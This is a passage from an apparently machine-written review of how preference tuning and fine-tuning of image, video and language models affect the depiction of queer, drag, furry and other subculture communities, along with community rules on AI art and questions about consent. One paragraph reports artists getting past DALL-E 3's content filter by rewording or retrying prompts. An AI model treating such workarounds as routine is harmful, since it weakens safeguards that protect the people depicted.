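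Guo and colleagues' 300 rewritten captions allow a more systematic comparison. For some of the generators, the table shows how far the HPSv3 score fell when the prompt asked for unconventional qualities, and how well the picture matched the rewritten prompt, as estimated by BLIP. A bigger fall in the HPSv3 score means the generator moved further from conventional beauty.

| Generator | Main aim of the tuning | Fall in HPSv3 score | Match with prompt |
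|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| DanceFlux | General appeal, plus match with prompt | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for the next two | 5.2 | 0.94 |
| PickScore version | General appeal | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| GenEval version | Following prompts | 4.9 | 0.96 |

DanceFlux is the clearest case of harm. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the original. It also had trouble with negative emotions. When the prompt asked for anger, its faces scored 0.27 for anger on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev. It was better at happiness, scoring 0.61 against 0.50. Flux Dev had probably already gone through some aesthetic tuning, so this comparison may understate the effect of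 tuning.

The results for the PickScore version of Stable Diffusion are more ambiguous. Its pictures stayed closer to conventional beauty, but they matched the prompts as well as before, and its success rate was not significantly lower (p = 0.57). A generator can apparently become more polished without losing its ability to follow unusual requests.

Tuning for prompt-following sometimes helped. The GenEval version and PrefFlux each matched the rewritten prompts slightly better than the models they started from, and PrefFlux was also better than Flux Dev at fearful faces (0.63 against 0.50). These gains are small, but they matter for requested output, because rewarding a generator for including every item in the prompt encourages it to draw the dress. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste instead of an average one, had the largest fall in HPSv3 score (4.4) and the best match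 (0.95) of the Flux models tested. However, it started from a different, rawer version of Flux, so its tuning may not explain the better match.

### Following a preference from votes to videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces a preference for men or women through votes, reward models and generated videos. Developers often tune video generators with reward models made for still images.

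The researchers first examined votes between a picture of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity, such as baking or reading. In HPDv2, the collection used to train HPSv2.0, raters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's votes, they favoured women for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because if men and women were equally likely to be favoured for each activity, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48%.

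Next, the reward models scored pictures of men and women performing 42 activities, paired with captions that didn't mention gender. Finally, the researchers tuned the same video generator with each reward model. Software labelled the person in each video, and human checks closely matched its gender labels.

| Reward model used in tuning | Its average preference, in standard deviations | Share of men in the videos |
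|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 for men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 for women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 for women | 69% |

The untuned generator showed men nine times out of ten, and tuning it with two of the three reward models made its output more balanced. A slight average preference for women in the reward model was enough to lower the share of men by more than 20 percentage points, although the reward models may also differ in ways the average doesn't show. But T2V-Turbo, a published video model tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other reward models, showed slightly more men than its untuned version (92% against 88%).

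Cai and colleagues then trained two reward models on the same pairs of pictures, labeling the man as preferred in every pair for the first model and the woman for the second. Tuning with the first model produced 98% men, and tuning with the second produced 65%. Because only the labels differed, this is strong evidence that preferences in the votes can cause the change in the output.

The study reports that tuning with HPSv2.1 reduced the over-representation of White people, but this result needs a correction. Its measure subtracts an even share from each ethnic group's actual share, and the published numbers only add up if the even share depends on how many groups appeared. On that basis, White people made up 89% of the videos before tuning and 93% afterwards. Before tuning, Black people appeared in about five of 420 videos and East Asian people in about seven. Neither group appeared after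 tuning with either version of HPS, though both still appeared after tuning with PickScore. The numbers are small, but they fit the prediction that tuning can remove looks the starting model rarely produces.

The software labeled everyone as a man or a woman, so its labels can't show directly what happened to androgynous people. Tuning with HPSv2.0 raised the share of videos with the same gender label in every sampled frame from 88.5% to 98.3%. Cai and colleagues treat this as a more stable portrayal of gender. The increase could reflect fewer visual glitches, but it might also mean that fewer people had an ambiguous appearance.

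### Stories about trans and nonbinary people

The most direct evidence on gender minorities comes from older language models. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models. The tuned versions had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers), DPO, or both. The models continued 90,000 prompts such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier marked each continuation as positive, negative or neutral towards the person. The table shows how many percentage points more often the continuations were negative for trans, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people described as men or women.

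| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Ovalle and colleagues report that applying DPO directly to the base model reduced the gap in three of the four cases. There is good evidence of improvement only for the two Pythia models, because the reduction for Llama 7B was just 0.2 points and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. In Llama 13B, DPO more than doubled the gap.

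Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together widened the gap in three models, but preference tuning didn't cause all of the increase. In Llama 13B, supervised fine-tuning raised the gap from 3.9 to 12.3 before DPO began. One of the preference datasets includes insults and sexual material, partly to demonstrate refusals. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that supervised fine-tuning may teach a model to reproduce the chosen answer's content because it uses only that answer, whereas DPO uses the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

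Some continuations about ordinary life became tragic after tuning. When a prompt described a character as an out and proud bigender person, the base version of Llama 13B wrote about a slow but important transition, while the version after DPO had the character "living a lie" and afraid of being fired. The researchers examined samples of continuations that went from neutral to much more negative, and the most common new themes were social rejection, hardship and sexual situations. Because they chose the samples for this change, the themes describe the worst shifts but don't show how often they happened. A classifier may also mark a sympathetic story about discrimination as negative.

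Ovalle and colleagues also tested whether the reference model's bias carried over. They paired insulting statements that differed only in the group described, and calculated which version tuning had made relatively more likely. Tuning favored the version about trans or nonbinary people in 51–92% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the reference model's leaning and the tuned model's choice ranged from −0.37 to 0.21. The starting model therefore matters, but the tuned models didn't simply copy its bias.

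More recent work uses different tasks, so it can't show whether this gap persists in current models. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to reduce bias between men and women in three language models from 2023 and 2024. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions, half of which gave too little information to answer, so the right choice was "unknown" or similar. Overall accuracy improved for most of the nine attributes they tested. On the questions with too little information, however, all three models became significantly worse for physical appearance, and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability. A developer who tests only for fairness between men and women could miss harm to people who look unusual.

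Reward models for text also vary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that five strong models did not share a direction of gender bias. One strongly favored male wording, and another favored gender-neutral wording even when the occupation suggested a gender. Tuning a language model with the second might make "they" more common in its stories, but the study measured the reward models' scores, not the output of models tuned with them.

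*BA-DPO* (2026) gives an extreme example of DPO amplifying a bias that raters share. A model that had used different demographic markers with equal probability used the favoured one with a probability of 0.96 after tuning. The amplification formula gives the same result for two equally common outputs if 58% of raters prefer one and β is 0.1.

### How much of this applies to dress and subcultures

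None of these experiments compared a man in a dress with a man in a suit, or used prompts for goths, drag performers or furries. The table shows the evidence each one can offer.

| Study | Minority trait tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mannering and colleagues | Unattractive faces | Same generators before and after tuning; separate tests of optimised noise |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Race and gender | Same generators with original and optimised noise |
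| Guo and colleagues | Unconventional style and negative emotion | Same generators before and after tuning in some cases |
| Cai and colleagues | Gender and ethnicity | Same video generator before and after tuning |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Trans and nonbinary identity, in text | Same language models before and after tuning |

The evidence for omission is strongest for race and gender, where both optimised noise and tuning changed who appeared by default. The best evidence for reversion concerns beauty and artistic style. Similar trouble seems likely with looks meant to be ugly or unsettling, such as some punk and drag styles. But a reward for polish and make-up could make glamorous drag queens more common while pushing out performers with a rougher look. The effect on gender-nonconforming dress is harder to predict, because reward models differ in which gender they favour and a reward for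 following the prompt may preserve the dress.

A direct test would use photographs of the same men in dresses and in suits, in similar poses. Raters, including men who wear dresses, would choose the better picture for the prompt "a man in a dress", and reward models would score the same pairs. If a reward model often scores the suit higher when the raters chose the dress, the reward model is at fault, not the votes. Researchers could then give that prompt to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its PickScore and GenEval versions, and compare how often the dress appears.

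## How communities use, adapt and refuse these models

A developer who knows where a model loses a look may be able to restore it, but the people who wear it may not want that. Some would like accurate pictures of themselves. Others object to the collection of their photographs, to the companies that would profit, or to image generators altogether. A repair needs the community's agreement, and what communities have already said and done suggests what terms they might accept.

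### Thirteen queer artists with GPT-4 and DALL-E 3

For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, researchers gave 13 queer artists in the United States unlimited access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 in early 2024. The artists, who included poets, painters and fan-fiction writers, used the models for five weeks and discussed them in online workshops.

One artist asked DALL-E 3 for "a queer person" and got thin, rich-looking people who seemed to be about 22, nearly all with rainbow clothes or pins. Another made 18 pictures with the same prompt and complained that they showed hardly any feminine people. A third entered the word "intimacy" 24 times. DALL-E 3 refused five of those requests, and none of the other 19 produced a same-sex couple. (With 19 pictures, the true rate could still be nearly 15%.)

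The service refused 401 of the group's 2,092 image requests (19%). The words most associated with refusal included "erotic", "kink", "lgbtqia" and "female", while "male" and "safe" were associated with acceptance. But one artist made 713 of the requests, so some of these associations may reflect that person's projects. The researchers present the associations as support for the artists' impressions, not as an audit of the filter.

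Artists also had trouble getting the styles they wanted. A Native American artist wanted pictures in the manner of Juan Quezada's asymmetrical pottery, but DALL-E 3 kept filling the empty spaces with repeated patterns, even when the prompt included "nothing repeats". Another artist wanted something "haunting" and got only neat, symmetrical pictures. This resembles the polish that preference tuning can add, though the workshops can't show which stage of DALL-E 3's development was responsible.

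The artists got around some of these problems by rewording prompts or trying again, since the filter sometimes allowed a prompt it had just blocked. Seven of them used GPT-4 together with DALL-E 3, for example to write more detailed prompts. One tried in a long exchange to get asymmetrical pictures this way, but failed. The models were more useful for conventional tasks, such as making reference pictures for crochet, sketches for clients and cover letters. But most of the artists seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in making art with them.

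### Losing access to older models

Several artists preferred older generators because of their faults. One liked how "messed up and mushy" earlier DALL-E pictures could be. When she asked DALL-E 3 for a badly drawn catfish, she got a polished picture with larger brush strokes. Camp, a taste for art that fails at being serious, has a long history in queer culture, so a generator that can't make a bad picture is less useful to some of these artists.

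OpenAI had meanwhile stopped supporting its web interface for DALL-E 2, saying that DALL-E 3 made higher-quality images. The study argues that image quality is a matter of taste. It recommends that developers plan for people who want to keep using old models, and suggests training a generator on the images with the lowest aesthetic scores.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it, but users of a closed service lose access to a model when the provider withdraws it. Auditors then can't repeat their tests on it either.

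### Artists who refuse

Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026). Ten were trans, nonbinary, genderqueer or gender-nonconforming, and about half took part in fan communities. Only one lived mainly from art. Eight never used generative AI and six rarely did. Nine disliked it and two liked it.

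The researchers invited people with positive or negative views, but most of those who answered their posts on Reddit and Twitter were sceptical. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why some queer artists refuse these tools than of how many do.

Their most common complaint was that developers had trained models on art without asking. One fan artist compared this to tracing, which fan artists condemn when the original artist hasn't agreed to it. They accept tracing a "base", a template published for others to draw over. Another artist worried that even a model trained with consent could use her work to make sexual or insulting pictures.

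The interviewees also valued art as a relationship between people. Several gave their work to friends and felt that generated pictures separated art from its maker. They expected employers to use the technology to cut jobs or shorten deadlines, but some objected less to private, unpaid use.

Refusing these models creates problems for artists. One artist now shows work only in person, which protects it but limits who can see it. Others described artists who had to defend themselves against false accusations of using AI. Some now record themselves drawing so they can prove a picture is theirs.

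Taylor and colleagues argue that absence from training data harms only people who want to be included. They suggest small models, built from work whose makers have consented, for artists who see some use for generators. Several interviewees liked the surreal pictures of early generators, and the researchers think a model for such pictures may need much less data. Their example of the style is Google's DeepDream, from 2015. They did not build or test such a model, and one designed for strange pictures would not help someone who wants a faithful portrait of a butch woman.

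### Rules at furry, fan-art and cosplay venues

Furry artists often draw other people's characters for pay, and furry sites were among the first to restrict generated images. Fur Affinity, an art site, banned them on 5 September 2022. Vice's *Furry Fandom Site Bans All AI Art* quotes the site as saying that AI programs "sample other artists' work" and reports that its goal was to support artists. Sonious's *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs* reports that the owner also said generated pictures were copying artists' signatures.

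Readers of that article disagreed about the ban. One argued that human artists also learn from other people's pictures, and that generators help people who can't draw express their ideas. Another compared AI methods to tracing. An artist said that views of their work had fallen by about half since generators arrived, though one person's experience can't establish the cause.

Fur Affinity has since broadened its rule. The version in AlternativeTo's *Anti-AI Art Communities* also bans painting over a generated image and using one's own art to generate new pictures. The second ban goes beyond the original complaint about copying other people, although most generators an artist could use for this would also have learned from other people's work.

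Furry conventions have similar rules. Anthrocon excludes generated images from its art show "because you did not create them yourself". Midwest FurFest's *Art Show Rules* for 2025 allow artists to use a generated image as a reference if they redraw the whole piece. Anyone who presents AI art as their own loses the right to show work in future years.

The company Grokio banned generated images on its furry network, Ferzu, from 18 December 2024. Grokio's *AI-Generated Images Rules Update* cites the "unique role that artists play in the furry community" and the unethical sourcing of training images. Grokio's other communities allow generated images if members label them and don't make money from them. Because the same company runs all these sites, the stricter rule on Ferzu probably reflects the importance of artists to furries.

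Inkbunny, another furry art site, permits images made with freely available models. Members must disclose their prompts, and they may not sell fully generated work or imitate living or recently deceased artists without permission. *Convince Inkbunny to treat AI image makers and 3D artists equally*, a petition that 3D modellers started in January 2026, reproduces these rules and alleges that the site doesn't enforce them. The petitioners weren't neutral, because they were angry about stricter rules for their own work. They also point out that many of the permitted models learned from art without the artists' permission.

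Art Fight, an event in which people draw each other's characters, classes the use of generated pictures as art theft. Animé Los Angeles, a convention for anime fans, treats them as counterfeit merchandise. San Diego Comic-Con used to let artists display work with AI-generated elements but not sell it. Hazra reports in *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI-Generated Material in Art Show* that the convention banned such work from its art show in January 2026, soon after the artist Karla Ortiz criticised the old policy.

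These bans are hard to enforce. Plagiarism Today's *The AI Wars Come to DragonCon* (2025) predicts that enforcement will get harder, and notes that organisers can close a small booth more easily than they can turn away a major sponsor.

The reported disputes over AI in drag concern particular productions. In July 2025, the television contest *RuPaul's Drag Race* posted an animated short that used AI-generated images, and later removed it. Fans had called it "soulless" and asked why the show hadn't hired an artist, according to PinkNews' *RuPaul’s Drag Race criticised after uploading (and deleting) ‘soulless’ AI animated special* (2025). Drag Society's *Stop! That! Train! director addresses claims of AI usage in film* reports that the director of *Stop! That! Train!*, a film starring drag queens, publicly denied that it contained any AI-generated shots.

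The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘RuPublicans,’ an Instagram account that reimagines GOP leaders as drag queens* (2023) describes how a married gay couple protested bills against drag by generating pictures of Republican politicians in drag. Their account gained more than 100,000 followers in two weeks. The couple exaggerated the pictures deliberately, with the politicians as their target.

The venues' rules concern who made a picture and who earns money from it. They set no standard for how a picture should portray a furry or a cosplayer, so pictures from a more faithful generator would still break them. Such a generator might make artists angrier, because it would compete better for their commissions.

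### A drag model built on agreed terms

The artist Jake Elwes has made image generators with the London drag scene. In 2019, Elwes added 1,000 portraits of drag performers to a large collection of faces and continued training an existing model for a week on a home computer. The generated faces dissolved into smears. In Staging Decadence's interview *Jake Elwes*, the artist explains that they wanted this effect to expose how conventional the original faces were.

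For a later work, *The Zizi Show*, Elwes filmed 13 performers at first and eventually 21. A neural network learned to reconstruct each performer's image from a tracked skeleton, so that one person's movements could animate another's body. Before using the footage, Elwes explained to the performers that the system would distort their bodies, sometimes grotesquely. Elwes paid them for their data, pays them again whenever the work is shown, and lets them withdraw. The work was meant to stay within the community. The New Real, which commissioned the show, adds in *The Zizi Show by Jake Elwes (2020)* that the performers had a secure server and a say in how their data was stored.

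These accounts come from the artist and the commissioner and don't include the performers' own views of the arrangement. If a performer used their right to withdraw, Elwes could easily delete the separate deepfake trained on that person. But Elwes trained the character Zizi on all the performers together, so removing one person's influence from it would probably require retraining it without their footage.

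In *The Zizi Show*, Elwes aims for more than better depiction, asking whether queer deepfakes lead to assimilation or inclusion, or instead help confuse the systems that collect data on people. This is separate from whether a model built on such terms can also depict people accurately.

### The dispute over visibility

People who want better depiction argue that absence and caricature do harm. The artist who typed "intimacy" described a "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented". One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees came to understand she was queer through fan fiction and fan art that showed queer love positively. Adding more training images was the most popular remedy in Ungless and colleagues' survey, though some respondents had fears about the data.

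Opponents reply that being visible can be dangerous. *Hyper-visible?*, an essay from the Schirn, a Frankfurt art museum, warns that repressive governments could use systems that recognise queer people to persecute them. People whom software can't classify may have some protection.

Improving an image generator need not improve surveillance, since the generator doesn't identify people, but the captioned photographs used to train it could also train a classifier that does. The risk is greatest if the photographs show identifiable people. A developer could reduce it by keeping the collection private or by using only pictures of adults who already perform in public. However, private collections can leak, and a performer who is safe today may need to hide under a later government.

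Models that depict these communities better can also produce more convincing sexual images. Vice reports that someone had already built a generator of furry pornography from pictures scraped from e621, another furry site. The danger is greater for real people, because someone could use a performer's photographs to make sexual deepfakes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing models, banned several kinds of fetish content and made content with real people's likenesses harder to find. The new content ban followed pressure from payment companies, which are not accountable to the people depicted or to the communities.

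Banning all sexual images would shut out people like the artists in the workshops who wanted to make erotic work and couldn't. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* therefore recommends letting users opt in to lighter moderation, combined with policies against intimate images made without the subject's consent. This approach treats the lack of consent, rather than nudity or kink, as the harm.

People object to copying partly because a company can charge for pictures in a style that a subculture developed and pay its members nothing. Defenders of generators reply that nobody owns a style and that artists have always borrowed from each other. That is a fair point about human artists, but they usually have to spend time learning a style, and other members of the subculture can confront someone who copies too closely. A generator can produce thousands of imitations for people who have never met the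 artists.

Some styles also depend on outsiders not understanding them. Queer in AI's *Don't ask DALL-E to Draw Trans People* (2023) describes its writer's attempts to signal to other queer people without alerting homophobes. If any advertiser could generate the signal from a short prompt, insiders might learn little from seeing it. Clothing companies were copying goth and punk styles long before image generators, though, and a picture doesn't give anyone an insider's knowledge or friends. The loss would be most serious for subtle signals that people use for safety.

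Members of one community can reasonably want different things. A drag queen who depends on publicity may welcome accurate pictures, while a man who wears dresses only in private may not, and a prominent organisation can't give approval on his behalf.

### What consent can cover

Compromises let community members make separate decisions about things that "better representation" groups together. With a consented dataset, people choose whether to contribute their pictures. With opt-in use, they can agree to an exhibition but refuse advertising or resale, and they can agree to one model without agreeing to every later one. A local model, which runs on the community's own computers, also protects members from a provider changing or withdrawing the model.

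None of these fixes the lack of consent for the base model's training data. Fine-tuning on 400 consented photographs still starts from a model that probably learned from millions or billions of scraped ones. Elwes's 2019 work began with faces from Flickr, and Elwes says the people shown had not given permission. A community may accept this if the result helps its members, but a developer shouldn't call the whole model consented. Local models also need protection, because anyone who copies the weights can use them without following the community's rules.

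Before collecting anything, a developer should ask:

1. Do you want this model to depict you at all? If members disagree, who can refuse, and for whom?
2. What would you use it for, and which uses should we prevent? Ask specifically about sexual images, advertising and software that recognises people.
3. Which looks do you want us to include, and which would you rather keep among yourselves?
4. Who appears in each picture, and who made it? A photographer can't consent for the person in the photograph, and a drawing may show a character that belongs to someone else.
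5. Could anyone lose their job, home or safety if the collection leaked?
6. What will we pay, and will contributors be paid again if the model earns money?
7. Who will hold the data and the model, and can you keep a version that we stop supporting?
8. If someone withdraws, will we only delete their pictures, or also retrain the model?
9. Who will judge the results, and can they stop the release?

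## Restoring a look with curated data and fine-tuning

Once a community has agreed to a repair, the developer still has to find out what is wrong. If a generator returns no drag king for the prompt "a drag king", its training data may lack pictures of drag kings, or the model may have learned the look without the name. Repairs range from adding a handful of photographs to doing a new training run.

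### Diagnosing the fault

The developer can describe the look in ordinary words, such as "a performer with a drawn-on moustache, heavy eyebrows and a glittery suit", and generate at least 50 pictures. If the description works but the name doesn't, the model needs to learn the name. If the look appears in only a few of the pictures, the model can draw it but seldom does, and changing the prompt or the sampling may be enough. If no wording produces the look, the model probably needs training on new pictures. Comparing the model before and after preference tuning can show whether the tuning caused the problem.

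### Collecting and captioning the pictures

*SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024) describes small picture collections for China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, at least five recruits who had lived there for five years or more each supplied 20–30 pictures with handwritten captions, so each collection had 150–200 pictures. The pictures covered nine categories, such as clothing, food and religion, each divided into traditional and modern. A drag collection could similarly cover the stage, the dressing room, the street and home, with a limit on the number of pictures of any one performer.

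Some of Liu and colleagues' pictures came from Google searches, so the collectors' agreement did not cover everyone shown. Scraping a community's work without permission can also produce bad data. Taylor and colleagues mention fan-fiction writers who wrote sexual stories to sabotage AI training.

The developer should keep all photographs of some performers out of training and can later use them to test whether the model has learned the look or only particular faces.

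Captions determine what the model links to the community's name for a look. If every drag king in the collection stands on a stage and no caption mentions the stage, the model may learn that a stage is part of being a drag king. Captions should use the community's name for the look, then describe what isn't part of it, such as the setting, pose and lighting.

Machine-written captions can lose important details. In *Multimodal Conditioning of Fine-Tuned Stable Diffusion XL*, Simanjuntak, Sianipar and colleagues (2026) used manually written captions for Ulos, a woven cloth of the Batak people of Sumatra. These captions gave each cloth's motif, shapes, arrangement, colours and cultural origin. They then trained a model to write seven-part descriptions. In one of these, the cloth's theme is given as "a structured 7-section visual representation", which apparently refers to the format of the description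 instead of the pattern. The description also omits which Batak group the cloth came from.

### Choosing a method

Textual inversion teaches a model a new word and changes nothing else. A generator converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. The developer invents a word, uses it in the captions for a few photographs, and lets training adjust only its numbers:

new word = the list v that minimises the average of (actual noise − noise predicted with v in the caption)²

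Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator from 2023, has two text encoders that use 768 and 1,280 numbers per word, so a new word consists of 2,048 numbers. Training changes only these numbers, so it can recover only what the model can already draw. If training doesn't produce a word that works, the network itself probably has to change.

DreamBooth changes the network, using about three to five photographs of one subject. The captions combine a rare word with a general one, such as "a zxq person". With so few photographs, every "person" might start to look like the subject, so DreamBooth also trains on pictures of "a person" that the original model made:

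total error = error on the photographs + λ × error on the original model's pictures

A larger λ preserves more of the model's earlier behaviour, including its omissions. If the original model never shows a man in a dress by default, training on its own pictures of men will reinforce that omission.

With its scaling factors, LoRA changes an original table of weights, W, by the product of its two thin tables, B and A:

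new weights = W + s × (α/r) × BA

Here r is the rank, α is a constant set before training, and s is the strength, which the user can change for each picture. If W has d rows and k columns, B and A together contain r × (d + k) numbers. A large attention layer in Stable Diffusion XL has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, so it has 1,280 × 1,280 = 1,638,400 weights. At rank 16, its add-on has 16 × 2,560 = 40,960 numbers, one-fortieth as many.

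A rank of 16 also limits the add-on to shifting the layer's 1,280 outputs in 16 independent directions. That may be plenty for one style of make-up but too few for a dozen unrelated styles.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, because it updates every weight, about 2.6 billion in the main network of Stable Diffusion XL. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier adaptations for China and Japan used millions of image-text pairs, more than cultures with less presence online can supply.

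A developer can also add the pictures before main training, so that the model learns the look along with everything else. But 400 photographs among the 1.2 billion pairs in the first stage of Microsoft's Mage-Flow would be one pair in three million. The developer would have to find more photographs, repeat the ones they have, or add them at a later stage that uses less data.

| Method | When it suits | What it can't restore |
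|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | The model can draw the look but has no word for it | Shapes or clothes the model never learned |
| DreamBooth | One performer wants pictures of their own character | The variety of a group |
| LoRA | A community has dozens or hundreds of varied pictures | A large vocabulary of unrelated looks |
| Full fine-tuning | A community has a very large captioned collection | Looks that are rare in that collection too |
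| Data added before main training | The developer is building a new model | Models that people already use |

### Results from small image collections

Liu and colleagues report the clearest before-and-after ratings, although they used an early version of Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned it with LoRA and added up to three terms to the training loss.

A memorisation penalty encourages the model to make similar predictions for a photograph whether it has the collector's detailed caption or a plain machine-written one. This makes it harder for an exact caption to reproduce its photograph. A perceptual term compares pictures by high-level features, such as the objects in them.

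A contrastive term uses the model's own mistakes. For each photograph, the untuned model draws its version of the scene with the same layout. Training then moves the tuned model towards the photograph and away from the untuned model's version:

contrastive error = max(0, distance from the photograph − λ × distance from the untuned version + margin)

Fifty-one people with experience of the five cultures ranked sets of four pictures from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The table shows the average ranks.

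| Model | Cultural representation | Lack of stereotypes | Lack of offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| LoRA with memorisation penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Perceptual term added | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Contrastive term added | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

This is good evidence that fewer than 200 pictures per culture can improve a model's output when someone asks for that culture. But the survey ranked pictures against each other, so even the best of four may be poor. It also left out ordinary LoRA without the extra terms, which most hobbyists would use. The version with only the memorisation penalty was less offensive than the untuned model in 63% of comparisons, a fairly modest gain.

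CLIP's score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell slightly, from 0.813 for the untuned model to 0.799 for the fine-tuned version people liked best. A developer who relied on this score would have rejected that version, even though the fine-tuning had worked.

Later projects lack this kind of comparison, so their evidence is harder to interpret. Simanjuntak and colleagues used LoRA to tune Stable Diffusion XL on 125 pictures of Ulos motifs, which they expanded to 431 by rotating and flipping them. Nine weavers and 30 other people rated the new motifs above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and the weavers' averages approached 4.5 for the most intricate patterns. Nobody rated the untuned model's motifs, so the ratings show that people accepted the results but not that tuning improved them.

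The answers to different questions were also almost perfectly consistent (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.991, where 1 is the maximum), so people may have formed one overall opinion instead of judging authenticity, colour and ease of weaving separately.

Duplicating training pictures can't replace collecting new ones. *CRAFT* (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Kandinsky 3.1 on pictures of Russian culture and duplicated the dataset 50 times to give more weight to subjects with few good examples. Twelve people compared the tuned model with DALL-E 3 on 120 prompts and found little difference overall. The tuned model still drew some subjects wrongly, partly because the dataset covered them unevenly.

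### Large fine-tunes by furry and anime fans

Fans have fine-tuned models themselves, using much larger datasets. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) lists anime versions of Stable Diffusion XL trained on 2.1 million to 20 million images. Most anime datasets draw on Danbooru, a site whose users have tagged more than eight million images in detail. For their own model, Park and colleagues put the tags in a fixed order: number of people, characters' names, sexual rating, general tags, artist, quality and year.

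Because it specialised in tags, the first version of Illustrious had trouble with ordinary sentences, especially long ones. It also struggled with "covering wound with left hand", because the data had few examples of such specific actions. It got a request for a male doctor wrong because Danbooru has far more female characters than male ones, and "doctor" is also the name of a character. Later versions handled the doctor prompt better after the developers removed unfocused tags and added generated pictures.

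Park and colleagues kept most of the comics and low-quality images that other developers throw out, and labelled images by quality from "worst quality" to "masterpiece". As a result, their model can make crude pictures in the style of Microsoft Paint on request. It would have suited the queer artists who tried and failed to get bad drawings from DALL-E 3. A community could likewise label looks that raters disagree about instead of filtering them out.

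Pony Diffusion V6, a popular fine-tune of Stable Diffusion XL, was trained on about 2.6 million images, split roughly equally among anime, cartoon, furry and pony art. According to the developer's page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, the developer ranked the images by personal taste, and about half had detailed captions as well as tags. The developer removed artists' names and let people opt out of the source data.

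Leaving out the names made it harder to copy an artist on purpose, but users also lost an easy way to control style. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart acknowledges that many users were disappointed and that style add-ons made by others became very popular. The model also sometimes draws false signatures, probably because it was trained on signed artwork. The developer's page includes no ratings by furries, so it is unclear how faithful they find the pictures.

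### Sexual material in hobby datasets

The V6 page reports equal shares of safe, questionable and explicit images, while AstraliteHeart's post says that over half were safe. These can't both be right, but either way the dataset contained a lot of sexual material. AstraliteHeart also says that the safe images weren't varied enough.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million images on CivitAI. The share rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Those figures reflect what people chose to post, and the classifiers used for some ratings wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. But sexual content also appeared in the training data. About half of the popular models with readable training captions had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised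 depictions of minors.

Automatic taggers can add such words even if the person training the model doesn't intend it. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the tagger for about 11,000 models, and more than 70% of those matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, which has many explicit tags. A developer who uses one of these tools should have community members check its tags before training.

The starting model also matters. When Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded full models on CivitAI with just "woman" or "man", most of the women in the images were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed the same bias, but less strongly. A derivative may still learn a particular style better than the original model. *AI for Cultural Heritage Textiles* (2026), an earlier study of Ulos, found that Protogen, a community-made relative of Stable Diffusion,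 adapted to the motifs better than Stable Diffusion 1.4.

An alternative to removing all sexual images from the training data is to always keep the tags that mark them as explicit. Training often drops random tags so that a model also works with short prompts, but if it drops these, the model can learn to produce explicit images nobody asked for. Park and colleagues always kept them, and report that users could then prevent explicit images by leaving the tags out of the prompt. They give no count, but the method might suit a community that wants erotic art on request and ordinary portraits otherwise.

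### Preferences from Montréal residents

A community can also contribute votes instead of photographs. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal, including disability, immigrant and LGBTQ+ groups. Participants reduced 634 ideas about good public spaces to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They then compared pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and the researchers used 35,510 of the resulting annotations to tune that model with DPO.

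In about 2,200 new comparisons, residents preferred the tuned model roughly 700 times and the original roughly 300 times (the published figures are rounded). The tuned model therefore won about 70% of the comparisons in which residents stated a preference, but about 1,100 votes, half the total, were neutral. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a later account of the project, treats the neutral votes as evidence that the values were ambiguous or in dispute.

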